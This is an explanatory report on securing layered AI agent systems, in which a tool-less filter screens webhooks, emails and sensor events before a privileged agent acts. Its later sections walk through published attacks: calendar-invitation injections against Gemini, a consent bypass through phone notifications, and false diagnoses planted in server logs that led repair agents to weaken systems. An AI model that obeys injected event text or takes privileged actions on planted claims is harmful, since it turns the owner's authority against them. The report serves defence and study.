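# Security of layered agent systems in which a low-privilege filter screens outside events for a privileged agent

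## What is a layered agent system, and why put a low-privilege filter first?

A layered agent system is a set of AI agents in which messages from outside first reach the agent with the fewest privileges. This filter agent reads each message and either drops it or passes something on to a privileged agent, which can take consequential actions such as opening a lock, running a command or spending money. Developers split the work this way partly to save money, because most messages need no action, and partly for security, because strangers may have written some of the text.

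*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent, following the programmer Simon Willison, as a large language model (LLM) that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an ordinary software function, such as one that sends an email or turns a lock. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request in an agreed format. A surrounding program recognises the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a step limit. A privilege is a permission that an operation requires. An agent's privileges depend largely on its tools, so an agent with no tool for turning a lock cannot open the lock, whatever it reads.

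Some agents act only when their user asks for something, while others also respond to events. An event is a message from outside that starts an agent without a request from its user, such as a sensor reading, a notification, a line in a log or a webhook call. A webhook is an HTTP request that one service automatically sends to another when something happens. For example, a courier's server might send one to a customer's server when a parcel leaves the depot.

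Outside events are risky because a model receives its developer's instructions and the outside message as one stretch of text. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in data the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may obey. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with queries that force the database to treat user input as data. David C doubts that LLMs will ever get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks one part as instruction and another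 as data.

If the manipulated agent has powers that the attacker lacks, the attacker can get actions carried out that they have no right to order, which is called privilege escalation. Sometimes the attacker can do this without injecting a command, by supplying false information that the agent acts on while trying to be helpful. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) call this data injection and distinguish it from prompt injection in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. In their example, a user asks an agent to look up how to install a program and then install it. The agent finds an attacker's fake guide and follows it because the task requires following a guide.

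### One delivery, from courier to phone

For example, a house might have two sources of events. A doorbell camera sends an alert whenever something moves at the door, and a courier company sends webhooks about parcels. Each webhook has a parcel number, a status, a time window and a free-text field called "delivery note". Both the driver and whoever booked the parcel can write in that field.

One morning the courier's system sends a webhook about a heavy parcel due between two and three that afternoon. The gateway, an ordinary program with no language model, checks who sent each event and starts the right agent. It confirms that the webhook came from the courier and starts the filter agent, which has no tools. The filter agent reads the webhook, judges that the owner would want to know, and writes the handoff, which is whatever it passes to the privileged agent. Here the handoff is "delivery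 today, two to three o'clock, heavy box." The privileged agent in this house, called the house agent, has one tool that unlocks the front door and another that messages the owner. It reads the handoff alongside the owner's standing instructions and messages the owner. The filter stops most camera alerts because they report a cat or a passing car.

The gateway's check proves that the courier's computers sent the webhook, but not who wrote the note. *Prompt injection*, a page in the documentation of the popular open-source agent platform OpenClaw, therefore treats the contents of such calls as untrusted even when they come from systems the user controls.

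The filter also cannot control what the house agent does after the handoff. In this delivery, the lock stayed shut because the house agent had no reason to open it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that filtering an agent's inputs does not control the later path from a proposed tool call to the privileged action.

How much a stranger can put into an event varies a great deal. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera monitor similar to the doorbell in the example, built on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. An object detector turns each frame into labels from a list of 80, and the system discards the image. Ordinary code compares successive frames and emits one of five event types, such as "person entered" or "object appeared". A small local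 language model then receives a record of under 100 tokens and either writes a one- or two-sentence alert for an operator or replies "No alert", in which case the operator sees nothing. Someone at the door can choose what to hold up to the camera but cannot get a sentence of their own into that record. The courier's webhook doesn't restrict text in this way, which is why the example relies mainly on the delivery note.

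The camera monitor was built for privacy and would make a poor filter for a privileged agent. Its language model takes about 43 seconds per alert on that hardware, and the program silently drops events when its queue, which holds only two, is full.

### The case for a cheap watcher

An always-on agent costs money even when it takes no action. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that by default checks on its user every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. Each check requires a paid model call, even when the assistant decides to stay silent. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for its small model (for prompts up to 100,000 tokens) and $8 for its strongest generally available one, according to its product pages *Claude Haiku 5.5* and *Claude Fable 5.2*. At 240 checks an hour and 1,000 input tokens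 per check, a day's input costs about 58 cents on the small model and about $46 on the strongest one.

The filter need not be a language model. In the same study of proactive agents, a small graph model replaced the LLM that decides when to wake the large model. The graph model has 1.16 million trainable parameters, takes about 11 milliseconds per event, and identified the moments that called for help better than any LLM trigger in the comparison. Letting it skip events cost less than running the large model on every one, and modestly improved the large model's suggestions, by an average of 3.2 points on the benchmark's combined score for precision and recall.

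A filter can also miss events. In *HiMe*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a health assistant in which a simple statistical rule monitors smartwatch data and calls the LLM only when the rule fires. They planted anomalies in recorded data and compared this setup with running the LLM on a fixed schedule. The rule cut token use by a factor of 49 to 121, depending on the model. With one small model, the share of anomalies found rose from 69% to 89%, because the model no longer had to search hours of normal readings. With two larger models, it fell from 57% to 43% and from 58% to 52%. Each model was tested on only 47 anomalies, and the figures for the rule count only cases where it fired, so they exclude any anomalies it missed.

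None of these three systems had an opponent, but the author of a delivery note might try to get past the filter. This creates a conflict between the economic and security arguments for the filter. OpenClaw warns that smaller and cheaper models are easier to hijack and advises against using weak ones to read untrusted content, which is the filter agent's whole job. But a smaller model isn't always easier to hijack. The page with this warning also cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against the small Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.5% against its larger sibling Opus 4.5, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship of the previous year. OpenClaw advises anyone who must use a small model to take away its powers, and a filter agent with no tools fits that advice. The security case for the design is that we should assume somebody will fool the agent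 that reads strangers' text, and therefore give that agent no power to act.

### Deputies and monitors

That thinking is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

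Nobody had broken into anything, and the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. A program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them has since been called a confused deputy. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user could not have supplied one for the billing file because they had none.

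The house agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the owner's authority over the door and acts on text that comes partly from the courier and partly from a stranger. David C goes further and calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because he thinks that, unlike a classical confused deputy, they cannot be repaired.

If the deputy can't be repaired, it can at least be split into parts with different privileges. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, did this to OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. Before the change, a bug anywhere in the code that handled network traffic could give an attacker full control of the machine. After it, an unprivileged process reads everything that comes from the network and sends a request to a small privileged process, the monitor, when it needs something done that it lacks the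 privileges to do. The monitor checks each request against a list of those allowed at that stage of the login and shuts down if the request isn't on the list. For example, the unprivileged process can request a digital signature but has no access to the signing key.

After this privilege separation, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges, without noticeably slowing the program. The separation would have greatly reduced the damage from several serious flaws reported in OpenSSH, including some that were unknown when the work began. An attacker who controls the unprivileged half can still send malformed requests to the monitor, so the interface between the halves needs the most careful auditing.

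Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applied the idea to language models. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while a privileged model has the tools and never sees that text. Free text from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one, because a manipulated model's output may carry the manipulation with it. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is awkward to build and makes assistants worse to use. Two years later, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere included the pattern among six recommended designs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports the designs' common principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action.

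Many agents in use don't separate trusted from untrusted data. The four popular open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined in 2026 all put both into one shared context.

Putting a filter agent in front of a privileged agent separates the two, but the design only loosely resembles OpenSSH's. OpenSSH's monitor is a small piece of ordinary code that accepts a short list of fixed requests. In the house, the privileged side is a language model, and what crosses the boundary is often a few sentences of English. Willison's rule forbids that kind of handoff. A layered system that allows it relies on the filter's output being safer than its input, and how well that assumption holds depends on what the filter does with the text.

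### Detectors and readers

"Filtering" can mean two different jobs. A detector decides whether an event is safe, then either blocks it or passes on the original text unchanged. A reader withholds the original and passes on its own summary or a few fields it has filled in. Given the harmless webhook above, a detector would have sent the house agent the courier's message word for word, including the delivery note. The filter in the example acted as a reader when it handed off "heavy box" instead of the original message.

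If a detector misses an attack, the house agent reads the stranger's full message, just as it would without a filter, and a false alarm makes the owner miss a parcel. Willison is sceptical of using AI to catch injections at all, because nobody can predict the shape of every attack. David C makes a similar complaint about blocking known bad phrases, since attackers can reword them in endless ways.

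A reader's failures are harder to notice. It keeps the stranger's exact words from the house agent, but its summary may repeat an instruction in politer form. The stranger's note may also contain no instruction, only a false statement of the kind that Kim and colleagues call data injection. If the reader summarises that statement accurately, it has done its job, but the house agent now receives the falsehood from a source it may have more reason to trust.

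Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested the same structure on emails. They started with 22,899 injection attempts from a public contest run by Microsoft and kept the 649 that still worked against a single agent running gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model. They then split the agent into a reader that could only store a summary and a second agent that could send email but saw only that summary. Two of the 649 attacks still worked. When the reader also had to put its summary into fixed fields (sender, subject, body summary, action items), none did. Fixed fields without the split let 92 through, so most of the protection came from the split.

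However, an automatic check, which Cheng and Tsao had set to record leaks but not block them, flagged 63.7% of injections as having leaked into the summaries. The second agent mostly received the attacker's material in some form and did not act on it. Cheng and Tsao credit the summaries' format, which strips away the persuasive framing. They may be right, but the contestants wrote their attacks against a single assistant that read the emails itself, and nobody in the experiment tried to write an attack that would survive being summarised.

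## How does an outside event travel to the privileged agent in practice?

Most of the steps between the courier's server and the front-door lock are ordinary programming. The documentation for OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, two open-source agents that run around the clock, covers these steps in detail. Both agents accept webhooks and let the owner decide whether a webhook starts a filter agent or goes straight to a privileged agent.

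### From webhook to tool call

The gateway listens at a web address, and the courier's server posts the webhook there. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration* page on webhooks, the gateway doesn't accept webhooks until the owner enables them and sets a secret token. It then rejects any request without the token and slows down a client that fails this check 20 times within a minute.

The token works like a password. Anyone who has it gets in, and according to OpenClaw, it doesn't establish who the sender is. Hermes normally checks a signature instead. The sender runs the message and a shared secret through a hash function and attaches the result, and the gateway repeats the calculation and compares the two results. A match means the sender knew the secret and nobody altered the message on the way. Nous Research's *Webhooks* recommends a format that also signs the time of sending. Hermes rejects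 such a message if its time is more than five minutes off, so someone who recorded a genuine request can't send it again the next day. But GitHub's signatures contain no time, and GitLab can send the secret itself instead of a signature.

Next, the gateway picks an agent. In OpenClaw, the owner writes an ordered list of rules, called mappings, and the gateway uses the first one that matches. A mapping can match on the address that received the request or on a "source" field inside the message, which the sender fills in. The owner can also list the agents that webhooks may start; otherwise, webhooks may start any agent. A program that posts to OpenClaw's general address for agent runs can choose the agent and the model, within any limits the owner has set.

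The gateway also picks a session, the stored conversation that supplies the model's history. Each webhook run gets a new session by default. Since version 2026.2.12, OpenClaw has by default rejected requests that specify a session.

The runtime, the program around the model, then assembles the context. Pirch and colleagues set this out as an algorithm. The runtime builds a system prompt from the agent's identity, relevant memories, the session's history, and descriptions of its tools and skills (written instructions for longer jobs). The event becomes the user prompt, so the courier's webhook appears where the owner's request normally would.

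A template controls how much of the webhook enters the model's prompt. In Hermes, the owner can write a sentence with named fields, which Hermes fills in. If the owner writes no template, Hermes pastes in the whole message, up to 4,000 characters. Nous Research advises naming the fields. A template with only the parcel's status and time window would leave out the delivery note. Hermes can also send the completed template straight to the owner's phone without running a model. For this parcel, that would do most of the filter's job without using any tokens, but the owner wouldn't learn that the box is heavy.

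Finally, the model starts its loop of tool requests. The available tools usually depend on which agent is running, not on what triggered the run, but both products make exceptions. A webhook run in Hermes starts with only four kinds of tool: web search, reading web pages, analysing images and asking the user for clarification. The owner has to edit a configuration file by hand to add more, so an agent that sets up its own webhook can't give itself command-line access. OpenClaw introduced a narrower exception in a beta release at the end of March 2026, which reduces the tools for runs that a paired device starts, including runs triggered by the device's notifications.

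### Who delivered it and who wrote it

As with the courier's webhook, all the checks at the entrance concern the sender. Nous Research warns that a valid signature "authenticates the sender, not the content." A signed webhook from GitHub proves that the message came from someone holding the shared secret, presumably GitHub. But GitHub's webhooks carry the titles of pull requests (proposed changes to code). On a public project almost anyone can open a pull request, and GitHub signs the webhook whatever the title contains.

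Email has the same gap, with two checks instead of one. When OpenClaw watches a Gmail inbox, Google's notification service contacts a small watcher program, which forwards the email to the gateway. A separate token protects each hop. Both tokens can be correct even when a stranger sent the email, because anyone who knows an email address can write to it.

Nous Research's advice on extra tools is somewhat hard to reconcile with its own warning. It suggests that owners may grant a wider set of tools to webhooks from senders they fully control. In its example, a local monitoring program wakes an agent with command-line access when memory runs out. The alert includes a "detail" field, which is fine if the monitoring program fills it with its own measurements. But if the program copies in text from another program's log, an outsider may have written that text even though the owner controls the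 sender.

So an owner has to trace each part of an event back to the people who could have shaped it. The table does this for common kinds of event.

| Event | Who can influence it | Does it carry free text? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery note | The driver and whoever booked the parcel | Yes |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can send the owner an invitation | Yes, in the title, place and description |
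| Notification | The app's maker and, for a message, whoever wrote it | Usually |
| Pull request on a public project | Anyone with an account on the code-hosting site | Yes |
| Log line | The program's developers and anyone whose input the program records | Often |
| Device name | Whoever can rename the device, including the owner of a nearby device that broadcasts its name | Yes, though short |
| Camera or microphone input | Anyone in view or within earshot | Yes if software transcribes speech or reads writing, no if it outputs only fixed labels |
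| Bare sensor number | Anyone who can change the conditions at the sensor or tamper with it | No |

Device names are easy to overlook because they look like settings rather than messages. The camera row depends on the software. A system that transcribes speech lets a visitor put whole sentences into the event, unlike the Raspberry Pi monitor described earlier.

A bare number can't contain an instruction, but it can still mislead. *Childproofing the Control Plane*, a February 2026 essay about agents in smart homes, describes a rule that turns on the bedroom lights when someone walks in, unless somebody is already there. In the essay's example, the lights stay off because the dog is in the room and the presence sensor can't tell a dog from a person. The sensor is working as designed, but the rule treats any detected presence as a person.

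### The reader agent that OpenClaw recommends

For untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends putting a reader agent with read-only tools, or no tools, in front of the main agent. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* gives a complete configuration of this setup for email, and most of it would work equally well for the courier's webhook.

A mapping sends each incoming email to an agent named "mail_reader". The list of agents that webhooks may start contains only this agent, so a webhook request can't start the main agent directly. Each email gets its own run in its own sandbox, an isolated tool environment with no access to the main workspace on the computer. The tool settings deny file access, shell commands, the web, the browser, scheduled jobs, gateway settings and paired devices.

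The reader's allow list contains exactly one tool, which reports the status of a session. The reader needs at least one tool because OpenClaw stops a run that has none before the model sees the email. The allow list also prevents the reader from getting any tool the owner later adds for all agents, because each layer of OpenClaw's tool rules can remove tools but can't restore a tool that another layer has removed.

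The configuration also has a template that tells the model to summarise the email as untrusted data and ignore its links and instructions. This is much weaker protection than withholding tools from the model. Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance written for the model works only if the model follows it, and that later text can override it. Even if the model ignores the template, it has no browser to open the link with.

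OpenClaw suggests testing the setup by sending an email with a harmless instruction from another account. The owner then checks the record of the run to confirm that the right agent ran in a sandbox and only summarised the email. An attempt to open a link or run a command counts as a failure. The owner has to check the record because a "200 OK" reply from the gateway means only that it accepted the job. Passing the test shows that the settings took effect, but one harmless email is little evidence of how the model would cope with a determined attacker.

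The published configuration has a filter but no handoff. The summary stays in the record of the run and no other agent receives it, so an owner who wants a layered system has to add the handoff. The obvious way to do that is with the tool for messaging another agent, but OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends taking that tool and three others away from any agent that handles untrusted content. Even with the tool, the recommended reader couldn't message the main agent, because the default sandbox rules confine a sandboxed agent to sessions that it started itself.

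The owner can relax those rules, or have the gateway send the finished summary to a chat channel where a person reads it. A handoff can also happen by accident. The example configuration turns off the announcement of results, but OpenClaw leaves it on by default. If the owner keeps that default and names no destination, the output of a successful run can appear in a main session as a notice that the run has finished. A reader's summary could reach a privileged agent this way.

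### Markers, special tokens and off switches

As one protection, OpenClaw marks where outside content begins and ends and labels its source as external before the content reaches the model. In most cases it also adds a longer security notice. It does this for webhook messages, web pages that an agent fetches and text extracted from attachments. The wrapping helps the model recognize outside text but, for the reason David C gives, can't force the model to treat that text as data.

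OpenClaw also removes chat-template tokens, which mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's own reply begin in a chat model's input. Users shouldn't be able to produce these tokens by typing, but some programs for running models locally convert a typed imitation into the real token. A web page or email could then forge a boundary, and the text after it would look to the model like its own earlier words or like instructions from the system. OpenClaw strips the known strings for several model families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. OpenAI and Anthropic do their own cleaning for the models they host.

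Stripping these tokens resembles the fix used in databases more than the markers do, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But it solves a much smaller problem, since an attacker who writes a persuasive note in plain English doesn't need special tokens. OpenClaw describes the measure as closing "one specific tokenizer-layer bypass."

Three settings switch off the wrapping: one for an individual webhook mapping, one for Gmail and one for scheduled jobs. All have "unsafe" in their names and are meant for brief debugging. OpenClaw strips the tokens in the same step that adds the markers, so switching off the wrapping probably removes both protections. By May 2026, OpenClaw's built-in security audit flagged the webhook and Gmail settings as dangerous, but it only warns, so operators can still run with them on. Hermes is stricter about its debugging switch, which skips the signature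 check. It won't start with that switch on if other machines can reach the gateway.

### Separate sessions and open channels

OpenClaw warns that a separate session doesn't remove an agent's permissions. A session determines which conversation the model receives, while the tools belong to the agent. OpenClaw's ready-made Gmail setup starts a fresh session for every email, but unless the owner names another agent, that session runs the default agent with all its usual tools. If the house worked this way, the courier's webhook would start a house agent that has no access to yesterday's conversation but can still unlock the front door.

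The second warning is that agents can message each other by default. OpenClaw's *Configuration* page on cross-agent tools also says that, by default, an agent with the right tools can list, search and read any session on the gateway, including conversations with other users. The owner can restrict this with a list of agents that may take part, but if the list is missing or empty, every pair of agents may communicate. Other OpenClaw lists work the opposite way. If the list of agents that webhooks may start is empty, webhooks can't start any agent. If the list of agents that a particular agent may message is empty, that agent can't send ordinary messages to any other. An owner therefore has to know what an empty list does before emptying one to be safe.

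Agents used to be able to read fewer sessions by default. OSV's *GHSA 6hf3 mhgc cm65*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a fix in version 2026.2.15 for session tools that exposed one user's conversations to others who shared the same agent. The fix limited agents by default to their current session and any sessions it had started. A later release reversed this. OpenClaw's *Release notes* warn people who run several agents on one gateway to review their access before upgrading, because settings left blank now allow agents to read and search each other's conversations. Advice from early 2026 that relies on the defaults is therefore out of date.

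The sandbox limits what the reader can look up, but an agent outside a sandbox can still read the reader's sessions. The record of a reader's run would normally include the original email, since the email was the prompt. If the main agent looks up that record to see what the reader did, it receives the stranger's exact words, and the summary no longer protects it. An owner can prevent this by narrowing which sessions agents can see.

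OpenClaw also has a send-only permission, which lets one agent message another without being able to read the other's history. This is the closest thing in OpenClaw to a proper handoff channel, subject to the sandbox limit already mentioned. It isn't one-way, though, because the house agent's reply goes back to the agent that has been reading strangers' text.

OpenClaw's open defaults make more sense given its security model, which puts one trust boundary around each gateway and assumes that everything inside serves one person or one group whose members trust each other. Agents inside that boundary can reasonably share their notes, and OpenClaw tells users who don't trust each other to run separate gateways. But a layered system needs a boundary inside the gateway, because the filter agent may end up following instructions from whoever wrote the last email. OpenClaw's *Security* describes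 the defaults as conservative. They are conservative about access from outside, since most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't process the message, but they are much looser about messages that get inside.

### Permissions by device in Home Assistant

Limiting an agent by tool can be too coarse, because if one tool operates every device in a house, an agent allowed to dim the lamps is also allowed to open the door. *Childproofing the Control Plane* proposes finer limits for Home Assistant, an open-source program that runs smart-home devices from a computer in the house. Home Assistant names most operations by device type and service, such as `light.turn_on` or `lock.unlock`, and applies them to a particular device. The essay proposes checking each of the agent's requests against rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, before Home Assistant carries it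 out.

In the essay's examples, the agent can see that locks exist but can never unlock one in the group of security devices, whatever its prompt contains. Other rules let it change lights and temperatures. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, so the agent cannot control devices outside the permitted groups. A rule can also set conditions, such as allowing the agent to heat the bedroom only if it is evening and the owner is home. The author had not yet connected the pieces when writing the essay, so the design is untested.

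The rules need careful wording. One of them forbids `garage.open_door`, but Home Assistant opens garage doors with `cover.open_cover`, which appears in the essay's list of operations. The rule as written would never match a real request. The garage would stay shut only because no other rule permits opening it, and a later rule that let the agent open covers, perhaps for the blinds, could also let it open the garage.

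The example rules also cover only what the agent may do, not what it may see. According to the essay, it's fairly harmless to know that the kitchen lights are on, but not that nobody is home and the alarm is off. A filter agent can receive that second fact without controlling any device, so the owner has to choose which readings it receives as well as which tools it gets.

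## What has been shown about attacks that arrive through events?

Most published demonstrations use events that contain text written by a stranger. Other attacks need no text and instead report something false, such as that the owner has come home.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

The best-known demonstration targeted Gemini, Google's AI assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) analysed 14 attacks on Gemini's web and phone apps and on Google Assistant, and carried out most of them on their own accounts. In the main attacks, the attacker controlled only the title of a calendar invitation. The attacker had to know the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to accept invitations from strangers. Users can limit invitations to known senders, but Google warns that this may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts.

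Gemini already resembled a layered system because it split its work among several agents. An orchestrator, the model that talked to the user, planned the work and called specialised agents, such as a Calendar agent that read and edited the calendar and a Home agent that controlled appliances. Only the orchestrator could start another agent. Each agent kept its context private and passed on only its output.

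When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the Calendar agent read the invitation and included its title in the output, so the attacker's text reached the orchestrator through the one channel that the isolation left open. The attacker had written an instruction to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then have the Home agent act. This delay got around Google's safeguards, which stopped an injected instruction from starting an unrelated agent immediately. Once the user replied, the orchestrator was answering a new message from the user, and starting agents was part of its normal job.

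Nassi and colleagues used calendar invitations to open a window, switch on a boiler and turn on lights. The Calendar agent could not control any of these itself, so the attack escalated privileges through a handoff to another agent. They used similar invitations to delete a calendar event, stream the user's video through Zoom and send the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

These invitations sat in the calendar until the user asked about it, so they weren't quite events. Nassi and colleagues expected later attacks to work without the user's question by targeting software that runs a model as soon as data arrives, such as Apple's notification summaries. A filter agent that runs on every webhook also processes data as soon as it arrives.

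The study also rates each attack's risk, using a method adapted from a car-security standard. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge, preparation time and what the user has to do. Higher scores mean an easier attack. Nearly every attack averaged 2.5, which counts as "very likely", because it took only a laptop, some computing skill, an email address and less than a day's preparation. Combining likelihood with each attack's worst effect put 10 of the 14 at high risk or above. (The paper gives this share as 73%, though 10 of 14 is 71%.) Four attacks were rated critical, including the one that opened windows.

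Nassi and colleagues then estimated the effect of five defences used together. One asks the user to confirm operations that involve outside data, and another compares what the assistant would do with and without that data. By their estimate, an attacker would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs and months of work. The average would fall to about 1.17, and no risk would exceed medium. Nobody tested this estimate, and the band for "unlikely" ends at 1.2, so one extra point on a factor such as expertise would return the six worst attacks to high risk. Gemini already had one of the five defences, isolation between agents, when the attacks worked.

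Google learned of the attacks in February 2025. It then required users to confirm sensitive actions, including control of devices, made Gemini stricter about links, and improved a classifier that screens content for injected instructions. It reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. In its reply, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live service. The paper shows that the attacks could work but gives no success rates.

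### A "yes" to the wrong question

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, soon got past the confirmations through phone notifications, and described the attack in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). The target was Gemini's voice assistant on Android, which can read notifications aloud. The attacker controls the text of a message, and any app that can raise a notification, including WhatsApp, Slack and SMS, will deliver it.

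The simplest attacks changed only what the assistant said. For example, Gemini could announce a message that a real contact had never sent. The attacker didn't need to know the contact's name, because the injected text could make Gemini take one from the other notifications. A driver would hear the fake message in their assistant's voice and couldn't easily check the screen.

Getting Gemini to use its tools was harder. The delayed trigger from the earlier study failed every time. However, Gemini would open the window if it had just asked whether to do so and the user had said "yes". SafeBreach inferred that Google's check compared the user's last words with the assistant's last output to decide whether the user had consented.

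The attack therefore put two questions in Gemini's reply. One was harmless, and the user heard it. The other asked about the window in a form that the user would not notice or understand, but it was still in the conversation record. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the check counted it as consent to the question about the window.

This made most of what Google had blocked possible again, including control of appliances and video streaming through Zoom. Unlike the delayed trigger, it also got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to set up a daily task that read out the user's recent messages. Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, so a message to a phone could affect the assistant on a laptop or smart speaker too.

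Asking the user to confirm is a sensible safeguard, but in this case the attacker had already influenced the model that worded the question. The software then treated the user's answer as agreement to something other than what the user understood.

SafeBreach reported the problem on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that an improved content classifier stopped the attacks. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Because the fix is a classifier, it stops only the attacks it detects. SafeBreach, too, shows recordings of the attacks but doesn't report how often they succeed.

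### False diagnoses in server logs

Companies use agents to repair their computer systems, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). An alert starts the agent, which reads the system's telemetry (logs, performance measurements and records of requests) and then proposes or carries out a repair. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

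Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed how an outsider can attack an agent through events using only access to a public website. Servers log failed requests, often including text the visitor supplied, such as the address of a page that doesn't exist. A burst of bad requests can therefore put the attacker's text in the log and set off the alert that activates the agent.

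The planted text gives a plausible but false explanation of the errors and a matching repair that would weaken the system. The agent is looking for a cause and a fix, and the log seems to contain both. The text does not order the agent to abandon its task, and the attack is close to what Kim and colleagues call data injection.

In the 2026 USENIX Security version, Pasquini and colleagues tested this on a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site, all running in isolation. They used two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, rolling back to a version with a known flaw, or loosening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times and counted a run as a success if the agent made the repair the attacker wanted.

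The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs. It worked 96% of the time with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, which more often identified the log entries as nonsensical. Both models are well out of date, so the rate could be quite different today. The hotel site was the hardest target, at 82%, because its telemetry recorded only web addresses, whose encoding garbled the planted text. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

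The attack also worked without an alert in 11 of 15 runs when the agent ran on a schedule and looked for problems on its own, even with the more resistant model and agent design.

The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing, often by adding true details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the web server. These details could fool an engineer who reviews the repair. In a layered system, the filter agent could similarly add true details to an attacker's false story before passing it to the privileged agent.

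Ordinary prompt injections did much worse than the false diagnoses. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard ones, three times each, in the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as hostile in just over half of the runs. Two commercial detectors, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, missed all of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the three flagged harmless text. They are designed to detect text that tries to take over the model, and a wrong explanation of a server error doesn't look like that.

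The defence that worked, a program called AIOpsShield, replaces outsiders' text without trying to judge it. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find, then looks for the marker in the telemetry to find where outsiders could write. It builds a template for each entry that contains the marker, and while the agent is running it replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused many errors.

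With this defence, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agent's success at normal work barely fell. Across 12 kinds of task with no attacker, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it.

These attacks were the same ones as before, so they were not adaptive. The defence can also fail if the setup misses an input, if a log entry has no regular structure, or if the attacker reaches the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool. Its main limit is that it suits only events the agent can handle without reading the text an outsider wrote. An agent can usually diagnose a server fault without knowing what a visitor typed, but if the same program replaced the courier's delivery note with "Note#12", the owner would not learn that the box is heavy.

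### Forged readings

Removing an attacker's text doesn't stop attacks that contain no text. Researchers studied such attacks on smart homes before language models were involved. Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) noted in *Peeves* that both attackers and faulty sensors can cause a home to record events that never physically happened. When an attacker causes this, it is called event spoofing.

Spoofing is useful to attackers because one device's report can control another device. *Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser* (2021) describes a burglar who can't access a security camera but has a stolen token for the service behind a smart switch. The burglar uses the token to mark the owner as "home", and the owner's routine then switches the camera off. Similarly, in an example from *Ruledger* (2024), a fake presence event puts an empty house into "Home Mode", which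 affects the lights and the back-door lock.

An attacker can also suppress a real event. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* (Ozmen, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls this masking. If a fire alarm's notification never arrives, a rule that unlocks the door during a fire doesn't run, and a filter that screens events has no notification to inspect.

Checking the sender doesn't guarantee that an event is true. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) reports an experiment on Matter, a current standard that lets smart-home devices from different makers work together. Software replicas with the credentials of a commercial Matter plug and three sample devices established authenticated sessions and fed false data to the home's controller. The replicas alone were unreliable, because the controller stayed with whichever copy of a device it had picked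 until that copy went offline. The attacker could overcome this with a machine that intercepted the home's network traffic.

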